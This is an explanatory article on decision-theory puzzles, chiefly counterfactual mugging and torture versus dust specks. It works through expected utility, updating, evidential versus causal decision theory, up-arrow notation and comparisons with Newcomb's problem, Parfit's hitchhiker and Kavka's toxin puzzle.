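# Counterfactual mugging and the 3^^^3 dust specks: two puzzles for expected-utility reasoning

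## What expected-utility theory says, and how large 3^^^3 is

Counterfactual mugging and torture versus dust specks are two thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. Both come from online discussions of rationality in the late 2000s, and both raise problems for the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes this idea as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

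In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and highly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin, sees it land tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Paying now gains you nothing, yet before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays. The puzzle is whether you should compute expected utility from what you knew before the coin landed or from what you know now.

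Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) offers a choice between fifty years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. The number 3^^^3 is finite but far too large to write out in digits. If every speck is a little bad and the badness adds up, the specks are worse. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a related case that involves probability, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an even larger number of people by magic if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but with that many lives at stake, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth may outweigh the loss of five dollars. Both cases raise the question of how large utilities can get.

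### Expected utility

A decision problem has acts, which are up to the agent, and states, which are the features of the world outside her control that affect how things turn out. An act and a state together lead to an outcome. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. Probability is a number between 0 and 1, which decision theorists usually read as a degree of belief, although the formalism works just as well with objective chances. The expected utility of an act A is then a weighted average:

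EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is its probability supposing the agent does A. The agent should pick the act with the highest total, or one of them if several tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome with a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it behind, she either gets wet, with a utility of 0, or walks dry and unburdened, with a utility of 10. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it.

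If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order but the advice flips, because leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. So the distances between outcomes matter as well as their ranking. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so doubling every utility or adding 7 to each never changes which act has the highest expected utility. In the dust-speck puzzle, everyone agrees that torture is worse than a speck, but they dispute how much worse it is and whether a number can express the difference.

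One argument for maximizing expected utility appeals to the long run. If you repeat the same gamble many times, independently, your average gain per round will very probably be close to the gamble's expectation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this gives little guidance for decisions that come only once. Both puzzles involve such decisions, and in counterfactual mugging Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again. A better argument comes from representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries obey a short list of axioms, then some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Critics dispute that rationality requires all of these axioms, and have attacked several, including the continuity axiom, which matters a good deal to the dust specks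 puzzle.

### Expected value and expected utility

The theorem guarantees that a coherent agent has some utility function, but it constrains very little which one. This leaves room for two quite different principles that are easy to confuse.

Daniel Bernoulli made this point about money in 1738. A lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances, has an expected payout of 10,000. Buying it for 9,000 makes sense for a rich man but not for a poor one, because each extra ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has. Suppose utility is the square root of wealth. A man with only 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps them and an expected utility of about 71 if he buys the ticket. For a man with a million ducats, buying the ticket raises expected utility slightly, from 1,000 to about 1,000.5. To maximise expected utility, the first man should decline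 the ticket and the second should buy it, whereas to maximise expected money, both should buy it.

The same difference arises when moral value is at stake. Suppose the value of a rescue is proportional to the number of lives saved, so that saving two people is twice as good as saving one. An agent who maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. An agent who maximises expected utility does the same with their own utility function, which may rise more slowly than value or level off. The table compares saving 100 people for certain with two gambles, under three utility functions of n, the number of lives saved.

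| Utility of saving n lives | 100 saved for certain | 10% chance of saving 2,000 | One-in-a-million chance of saving N |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (the same as value) | 100 | 200 | beats the certain rescue once N passes 100 million |
| √n | 10 | 4.5 | beats it once N passes 100 trillion |
| n / (n + 1,000) | 0.091 | 0.067 | never beats it |

An agent with the square-root function is risk-averse: she turns down a gamble that would save twice as many lives in expectation. But her utilities are unbounded, so a large enough prize will always persuade her to gamble, however small the chance of winning it. Only the last function is bounded. It stays below 1, so a one-in-a-million chance of any prize contributes less than 0.000001 to expected utility, which is well short of 0.091. Risk aversion is therefore different from bounded utility, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 3^^^3 lives would persuade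 the agent with the square-root function but not the one with the bounded function. All three agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Choices that affect several people's lives require comparing utilities between people, which one person's bets do not. Many decision theorists take utility to measure only an individual's preferences, and on that reading it is unclear what it would mean for Alice's utility of 10 to equal Bob's. The philosopher John Broome instead reads utilities as measures of objective betterness. Counterfactual mugging can be analyzed using only one person's preferences about money, but the dust specks harm different people, so any verdict requires aggregation, which means combining those separate harms into a single overall value.

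### Updating

An agent updates on an observation E by replacing its prior, the probabilities it held before observing E, with probabilities conditional on E. The new probability of a state s is P(s and E) / P(E).

The walker with the umbrella can use the sky at dawn to update her probability of rain. Her prior is 0.6, and in this example the dawn is clear before 20% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones. The probability of a clear dawn followed by rain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and that of a clear dawn followed by a dry day is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probability of a clear dawn is 0.44. If she sees one, her probability of rain falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%. On the original utilities, leaving the umbrella is then worth about 7.3, compared with 5 for taking it. If the dawn is cloudy, her probability of rain rises to about 86% and she should take the umbrella.

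She could also have decided the night before by choosing a policy, a rule that fixes what she will do after each observation she might make. "Leave it if the sky is clear, take it otherwise" has an expected utility of 6 under her prior, better than always taking the umbrella (5) or always leaving it (4). Under the best policy, she does exactly what she would choose after updating. This is because what she gets on a clear day depends only on what she does on a clear day, so she can work out each case separately without lowering her expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, what you receive if the coin lands heads depends on what you would do if it landed tails, so the best policy can include an act that is not the best one after updating.

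### Evidential and causal decision theory

The formula for expected utility leaves vague what it means to suppose that the agent does A. Philosophers have two main answers, which agree in the umbrella example but disagree in other cases, including a medical one. The philosopher Reuben Stern describes a world called Big Tobacco's Dream, in which a gene accounts for the entire correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, and that a fifth of carriers get cancer and nobody else does. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100.

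Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good a world the agent should expect, given that she does them. In Richard Jeffrey's version, P_A(o) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, P(A and o) / P(A). If our agent smokes, she has an 80% chance of being a carrier and so a 16% chance of cancer, which gives smoking an expected utility of 1 − 16 = −15. If she abstains, her chance of cancer is 2% and the expected utility is −2. EDT, applied in this simple way, recommends abstaining, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Some evidentialists reply that the craving already gives her most of the evidence that she is a carrier, so smoking would add little. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected more fundamentally that a person should not assign probabilities to her own acts while she is deciding, which would leave Jeffrey's ratio undefined.

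Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, and holds fixed the probability of everything outside the agent's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Leonard Savage's formula captures this by using the same probabilities for the states whatever act the agent is considering, and evaluating what the act would lead to in each state. Let g be the agent's probability that she carries the gene. Smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 20g and abstaining has −20g. Smoking comes out ahead by 1 for every value of g, so under CDT she should smoke.

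The walker's case produces no such split because taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. When acts carry no evidence about the states, and act and state together settle the outcome, Jeffrey's and Savage's definitions give the same number. The most famous case where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which also involves a predictor. EDT and CDT disagree about which links between act and outcome should count. Omega's coin raises the separate question of whether the agent should update on what she has learned before she calculates expected utility.

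### Up-arrow notation

The number in the dust-speck problem, 3^^^3, is written in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976 for very large integers. Knuth drew arrows, but people typing online use carets instead. Just as multiplication is repeated addition and exponentiation is repeated multiplication, each extra arrow stands for repeating the previous operation.

One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, 3^(3^3). A tower is evaluated from the top down, which gives 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987; working from the bottom up would give only 27^3 = 19,683. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

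Yudkowsky builds 3^^^3 by starting with 1 and repeatedly raising 3 to the power of the current result. Each step adds a level to the tower of exponents.

| Steps | Number reached | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3^^2 | 27 |
| 3 | 3^^3 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 4 | 3^^4 | a number about 3.6 trillion digits long |
| 5 | 3^^5 | a number whose digit count is itself about 3.6 trillion digits long |
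| 7,625,597,484,987 | 3^^^3 | |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, a number with only 81 digits. The fourth step of the recipe gives a far larger number, though one could still print it; Yudkowsky estimates that this would take 100 square kilometres of paper. The fifth step gives a number with more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so it could not be printed even at one digit per atom. More than 7.6 trillion steps then remain.

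Dividing 3^^^3 by even a very large ordinary number barely changes its exponent. Write 3^^^3 as 3^X, where X is a tower one level shorter. Since 10^80 is about 3^168, dividing 3^^^3 by the number of atoms in the universe lowers the exponent from X to about X − 168. Dividing it by 3^^4 lowers the exponent by 7.6 trillion, which also makes no practical difference because X is so large. If totals are what count, making each dust speck 10^80 times milder would therefore do almost nothing to the total. The same is true of multiplying the stakes by any probability a person could write in ordinary notation.

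A fourth arrow gives 3^^^^3, the number in the mugger's threat. It appears in a sequence of towers of 3s in which the value of each tower is the height of the next. The first three members are 3, 3^^3 and 3^^^3, so the fourth is a tower 3^^^3 levels high. The member at position 3^^^3 is 3^^^^3.

Yet 3^^^3 takes only five characters to type. A program to calculate it would need only a few lines, given unlimited time and memory, which is why Yudkowsky remarks in *Pascal's Mugging* that the number contains very little information. By contrast, nearly all integers below 3^^^3 have no description much shorter than their own digits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than there are integers in that range. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds one character. Pascal's mugging depends on this brevity, because under standard formal versions of Occam's razor a hypothesis is less probable the longer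 its shortest description is, and the stakes in a threat can grow enormously while its description hardly lengthens.

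## The counterfactual mugging problem

Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009. In his story, the fair coin has already landed tails when Omega tells you about the bet and asks for your $100. Nothing else in the world depends on your answer. If the coin lands heads, Omega never asks, but it can still work out what you would have done on tails.

If the coin lands heads, you have nothing to decide. Omega predicts whether you would have paid if asked, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have and nothing otherwise. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for the money regardless of what it expects you to say, and leaves after you pay or refuse.

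Omega's request is consistent with either answer, because Omega never announces its prediction and, on tails, asks both people who will pay and people who will refuse. Some readers suspected a contradiction because they could not see how anyone still has a choice once Omega has foreseen it.

### The sums before and after the toss

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
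| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails, the probability of heads is 0. If you update on that, the heads column drops out, and you compare losing $100 with losing nothing. The advice therefore changes from paying to refusing, even though the payoffs are the same as before.

These sums are in dollars, and an agent's utility might not be proportional to money. This makes little difference here because the prize is a hundred times the payment. Suppose an agent has only $100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. If she refuses to pay, her utility is 10. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected utility of about 50, even though she would lose everything on tails.

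Nesov closes by asking whether giving up the $100 for a counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". He explained in the comments that he designed the case so that the decision he considers correct looks like losing.

### What the stipulations rule out

Omega's honesty removes the obvious reason to refuse, which is that a stranger with this story is probably a fraud. A commenter estimated that committing to pay is worthwhile if the chance that Omega is both trustworthy and right is at least 0.01, since the expected prize is $5,000 and the expected cost is $50. That threshold is a little too low, because a fraud would announce tails and ask for the money every time. If g is the probability that Omega is genuine, the policy of paying is worth 4,950g − 100(1 − g), which is positive only when g is above about 0.02. Nesov sets g to 1. For readers who found that hard to imagine, Yudkowsky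 suggested a world in which Omega is a known feature of the environment and has long kept promises of this kind. The stipulation also sets aside rival predictors, such as the commenters' "No-mega", which rewards people who would refuse.

Omega also made the bet without consulting you, so refusing to pay does not break a promise, whereas it would if you had agreed to the bet before the toss and lost.

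You also could not have precommitted, because in Nesov's story you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. If you had known about it in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000, or any sum above $100, for refusing to pay. Paying would then be the better act even after you updated on tails, because you would lose $100 instead of $1,000. As several commenters noticed, people who read about the puzzle can make this commitment today. If p is their chance of ever meeting Omega, the commitment is worth p × $4,950, which is tiny but positive. The puzzle, however, is about someone who has made no such commitment.

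The postscript also rules out reputation and better prospects in a later round as reasons to pay. One commenter was willing to pay only if there would be more tosses, and Nesov replied that Omega flies out of your galaxy as soon as the transaction is over.

The other loophole comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of reality. If the coin depended on such an event, another version of you would really receive the $10,000, and you might pay for his sake. Nesov therefore assumes that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all branches, so that almost no version of you receives the prize.

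Some readers objected that a coin is not fair if Omega can foresee the result. Nesov answered that the calculation requires only that heads and tails were equally likely to you, given what you knew beforehand, even if Omega knew the result all along. In one of his examples, Omega will not toss the coin for another thousand years, but it foresees tails and asks for your $100 now. Another commenter pointed out that Omega's knowledge of the coin must not have influenced its decision to offer the bet. If Omega proposed the game only when it foresaw tails, the offer would be evidence of tails, and the probability of 0.5 would be wrong.

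### A predictor that makes mistakes

The conflict does not depend on a perfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy you have. A payer now misses the prize when Omega wrongly takes her for a refuser, and a refuser wins it when Omega wrongly takes him for a payer. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Pay: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × q × 10,000 = 5,000q − 50

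Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − q) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000q

Paying is better when 10,000q is greater than 5,050, which means when q exceeds 0.505.

| Omega's accuracy, q | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

The threshold is this low because the prize is so much larger than the price. For a price c and a prize R, a policy of paying has the higher expected value when q exceeds 1/2 + c/(2R). With a prize of only $200, Omega would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

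For paying to be the better policy, Omega needs some ability to tell payers from refusers, and a good overall record doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 90% of people would refuse, and a predictor guesses "refuse" for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, but it never gives anyone the prize, so paying is a pure loss. Let a be the probability that Omega expects payment from someone who would pay, and b the probability that it expects payment from someone who would refuse. The policy of paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and the policy of refusing is worth 5,000b, so paying is better when a − b is greater than 0.01. The predictor that always guesses "refuse" doesn't meet this condition, because its a and b are both zero.

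The basis for the prediction also matters. One commenter imagined an Omega that only reads what people have written about the puzzle online. If someone posted "I would pay" a month ago, Omega makes the same prediction whether she would now pay or refuse, so for her a equals b and she does better to refuse.

An ordinary person might be able to predict accurately enough to play Omega. One person in the discussion thought of doing so with his friends and estimated that 59% of them would hand over the money, but he never tried it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), a paper on Newcomb's problem, argues that moderately good prediction is feasible without anything fantastical, but that nearly perfect prediction would require an accurate simulation of the participant's thoughts.

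Nesov's stipulations do not explicitly rule out an Omega that makes its prediction by simulating you being asked for $100. If Omega does this, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the person. If you are the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real you $10,000, which is a reason to pay even after you have updated on tails. Nesov replied that Omega need not run such a simulation, and might only have to check which decision theory you follow. If the 2026 paper is right, this reply is doubtful for an Omega that is almost never wrong. It works well enough for one that is right 60% of the time, and the policy of paying is still worth $950 more than refusing before the toss. A fallible Omega may therefore make for a cleaner puzzle than the original.

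### The beggar and the god

In 2007, two years before Nesov's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a very similar case that he had heard from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. If she meets a beggar, she can give him a penny or keep it. If she meets a god, he gives her a gold coin only if she would have given a beggar a penny.

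The beggar corresponds to tails and the god to heads. If a gold coin is worth G pennies and the traveller meets a beggar on a fraction b of days and a god on the rest, a policy of giving earns her (1 − b)G − b pennies a day on average, while keeping her pennies earns nothing. Giving is the better policy if she meets fewer than G beggars for every god.

Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions now to maximise expected utility as you now see it, then stick to the plan. Under this rule, the traveller should give. Easwaran agreed that this is the best plan before she knows whom she will meet, but he found it very odd to part with a penny so that a counterpart who meets a god can have the gold. Von Korff replied that if people could get food only this way, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread quickly.

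That answer relies on the meetings happening every day, which would make the givers visibly richer over a year. Someone who pays Nesov's Omega after tails is $100 poorer and has no later meetings in which to make up the loss. In a comment thread that opens with the question *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?*, one participant preferred the beggar version for this reason. A traveller facing a beggar can still tell herself that being a giver pays overall, but that thought doesn't help after a single toss.

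Repetition is a weaker reason to give than it first appears, though. Tomorrow's god will consider only what she would have done for a beggar tomorrow, so giving a penny today does not get her gold tomorrow. Nesov made the same point about repeated games with Omega, which ignores your choices in earlier rounds. Another commenter replied that the reasoning that leads you to refuse today will probably lead you to refuse next time. On that view, today's choice is evidence about later ones even if it does not cause them.

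A known final day causes a further problem. On that day the traveller can expect no future gold, so if future gold is her only reason for giving, she will keep her penny. But then she also has no reason to give on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. The gods can follow this reasoning too, so she never gets any gold.

### The neighbour's ticket

One of the first commenters on Nesov's post tried to bring the problem closer to everyday life. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Buyers scratch their tickets one at a time, and when the company's van reaches your house, two tickets are left and the prize is unclaimed. You are out, so your neighbour and best friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. When you get home, he asks for his $100 back.

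Several people said they would pay Bob, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. If you repay Bob whether the ticket wins or loses, the arrangement is worth $4,900 to you before the ticket is scratched, almost the same as Omega's bet. The commenter who devised the case called the two cases exactly analogous.

The two cases differ in ways that make it easier to pay Bob. He lost $100 trying to do you a favour, while nothing suggests that Omega has lost anything. You will also still live next door to him, so paying him earns goodwill and encourages him to do the same again. We could remove these differences by making Bob a stranger who is about to leave the country.

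The more serious difference is what happens if the ticket wins. As another commenter noted, the story leaves unclear whether Bob would then have withheld the $10,000 from a neighbour who would not have covered a loss. If he would have handed it over regardless, your willingness to repay him never earned you anything. You may owe him the money out of fairness or gratitude, but repaying has no higher expected value as a policy than refusing. To match Omega's bet, Bob would have to be a good judge of character who gives the winnings only to someone he thinks would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Few people who feel they owe Bob the money are likely to imagine him that way.

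A second lottery analogy, from the thread about practical applications, suggests refusing to pay. Suppose a ticket had a positive expected value before the draw, and its owner offers to sell it to you at cost after it has lost. Buying it would be absurd. Another participant objected that this example leaves out the predictor. In an ordinary lottery, your willingness to buy losing tickets after the draw has no effect on who wins. The earlier analogy, which makes paying seem natural, also leaves out the predictor, which is what creates the puzzle.

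### A card game with the same structure

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related game without a coin or an offer from Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob cannot see a hidden card, but he is very good at working out how Alice plays. They play only once, and Alice draws a Low card.

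| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a Low card, hide a High one | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide either card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice draws the Low card, she does best to show it, because Bob's probability that she has the High card then falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if that is how she plays, Bob can infer that she has the High card whenever she hides her card. If she would hide either card, he learns nothing and says 0.5. Hiding the Low card costs her 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn High. Bob's reasoning about Alice plays the same role as Omega's prediction. The same problem can arise for anyone with a secret, since a person who always speaks up when she has nothing to hide reveals that she has a secret when she stays silent.

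## How counterfactual mugging differs from Newcomb's problem

Counterfactual mugging looks like a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for passing up a smaller sum of money. One popular argument for passing up the money in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so end up richer. That argument doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging once Omega's coin has landed tails. Three intermediate puzzles help show where the argument fails.

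### The two boxes

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969, having learnt it from the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor examined you earlier and put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, but left it empty if it expected you to take both. Its predictions are correct for 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. It can no longer change what is in the boxes.

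| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, your choice counts as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability R, the two options are worth:

One box: R × 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R at 0.99, this gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so you should take one. One box gives more whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

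Under CDT, your choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so the probability p that it is full is the same whatever you do. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

One-boxers point out that nearly all of them leave with a million dollars, while nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000.

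### The dispute in 2026

The statistician Radford Neal wrote in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem had not led to a consensus. Neal sides with CDT. He thinks a moderately good predictor could feasibly work by sorting people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicting that each person will choose what people in their category usually choose. He hopes that everyone who considers this ordinary mechanism will agree that leaving the $1,000 behind gains nothing. He makes an exception for a predictor that simulates your thoughts, because CDT itself recommends taking one box if you might be the simulation.

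*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) asks which theory a policy-maker should promote if she could get a whole population to follow it. Sjölander assumes that people who follow EDT take one box and people who follow CDT take both. CDT earns more only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes by less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The switch would not affect a predictor that looks only at age and sex, so CDT would earn everyone $1,000 more. If the predictor can detect how people reason, EDT will probably do better.

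A causal decision theorist can accept this result. It may be a good reason to teach people one-boxing before the predictor examines them, but it gives someone already facing the boxes no reason to leave the $1,000. Omega's bet has a threshold of the same form, $100 divided by $10,000, or 0.01. So the two problems look alike to someone choosing a policy in advance, and differ only when someone has to act in the situation itself.

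Two-boxers also disagree about why you should take both boxes. The standard argument relies on the principle that you should never choose an act that does worse however the things outside your control turn out. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject that principle but still recommend taking both boxes, on different grounds.

Others doubt that EDT favours one box in realistic cases. Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* that José Luis Bermúdez thinks a real participant could gather all the readily available information about the prediction before choosing, so she would learn nothing new from her choice. Neal discusses such a case, in which an oracle has asked a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and the contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty.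 Taking one box would no longer be evidence that it contained money, so even a follower of EDT would take both.

### Three puzzles in which the agent already knows

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why the prediction has to be about what she would do on seeing the second box full. If it were only about whether she will take one box, a contrary agent could take one box when the second was empty and both when it was full, so the prediction would always be wrong.

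Suppose she sees the million. Under CDT she should still take both boxes. Under EDT she now should too, because she can see what is in the box and her choice is no further evidence about it. But the predictor foresees this, so people who follow either theory usually find the second box empty. On average they win 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 if the second box were full, but take it if the second box were empty, wins an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

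According to *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a follower of EDT facing an almost perfect predictor would pay up to $998,999 to avoid being told the prediction, although she could get the same benefit for free by ignoring what she was told.

The hitchhiker problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both CDT and EDT she should refuse. If she can foresee that she will refuse, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

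Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Parfit's Hitchhiker is the transparent Newcomb's problem in another setting. In each, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if they expect her to give up $1,000 afterward. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this difference, partly because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* also notes that the driver's motives are easier to understand than Omega's.

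Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is about an intention. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes the original from the January 1983 issue of *Analysis*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the afternoon. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and if you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to.

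The billionaire tests your state of mind at midnight and doesn't need to predict anything. But if you can intend only what you expect to do, the test has much the same effect as a prediction that you will drink. Kavka assumed a perfect test, whereas Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%. Even at 70%, a sincere statement would pass 70% of the time and a lie 30%, so being able to form the intention would be worth $400,000 on average, minus whatever you would give to avoid a day's illness. In Wapner's model, there is a best course of action, but he concludes that following it would be irrational.

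### Four questions about the five cases

In these cases, the sacrifice is leaving the $1,000 behind, paying the driver, drinking the toxin or giving Omega $100. The last column of the table compares a person who would make the sacrifice with one who would not, assuming that the prediction or test is accurate.

| Case | Does she already know the fact that matters? | Which act does the prediction concern? | Does her policy influence what she observes before acting? | Is a payer better off in the actual world? |
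|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | The one she is now choosing | No, the box is closed | Yes, $1,000,000 against $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | Yes, she sees the million | Her choice on seeing a full box, which she may never see | Yes, payers find the box full | Yes, $1,000,000 against $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Yes, she is in the city | Paying in the city, which she may never reach | Yes, payers reach the city | Yes, alive and $1,000 poorer |
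| Toxin | Yes, the money has arrived | Drinking in the afternoon, which comes either way | Yes, payers find the money in their accounts | Yes, a million for a day's illness |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes, the coin landed tails | Paying after tails, which may never come up | No, the coin ignores her policy | No, $100 poorer |

In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays Omega only after tails and benefits only after heads, so nobody who pays has received anything or ever will. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who expects the hitchhiker to pay takes her to the city, so the rescue and the payment happen in the same world. Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the payment as a sacrifice that comes after the benefit. Counterfactual mugging's other features are less distinctive. The agent also knows the outcome in the three intermediate cases, and the driver, like Omega, has to predict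 a choice in a situation that may never arise, since the hitchhiker may never reach the city.

In all five cases, paying leaves the agent worse off if everything except her act stays the same. Once the boxes are filled, leaving one behind costs $1,000, and a hitchhiker who has reached the city would be richer if she kept her money. Causal decision theorists compare acts this way, and the comparison gives the same result for Omega's request as for the other four cases.

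Counterfactual mugging differs from Newcomb's problem in how the agent would have fared with a different policy, if the prediction had changed to match and everything her policy does not influence had stayed the same. A one-boxer with a two-boxer's policy would probably have found $1,000 instead of a million, and a hitchhiker with a refuser's policy would probably have died in the desert. But someone who pays Omega after tails would still have seen tails if she had been a refuser, because the coin did not depend on her policy. Omega would still have asked for $100, and she would have kept it. In the world she is actually in, being a payer only costs her money.

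David Gauthier's view of commitments gives different answers for the hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. As *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes it, you can rationally abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never made one. Without her commitment to pay, the hitchhiker would have stayed in the desert, so she should keep it. After tails, paying Omega leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never made a commitment, so you may refuse.

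### Arguments that carry over to Omega's bet

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem. Followers of CDT and EDT would both commit in advance to leaving it if they could, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, and people who leave it end up richer.

The first argument also applies to Omega's bet, because anyone who expected the bet would want to bind herself to pay before the toss. To see how the second applies, suppose Omega asks for the $100 while the coin is still covered. If the coin is heads, Omega will return the $100 and has already deposited $10,000 in the account of anyone it expected to pay. Under EDT, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. Under CDT, paying has no effect on whether the deposit was made, so it only costs an average of $50. The two theories disagree just as they do in Newcomb's problem.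 If Omega uncovers the coin and it shows tails, both recommend refusing. A follower of EDT would therefore pay almost $4,950 beforehand to keep the coin covered.

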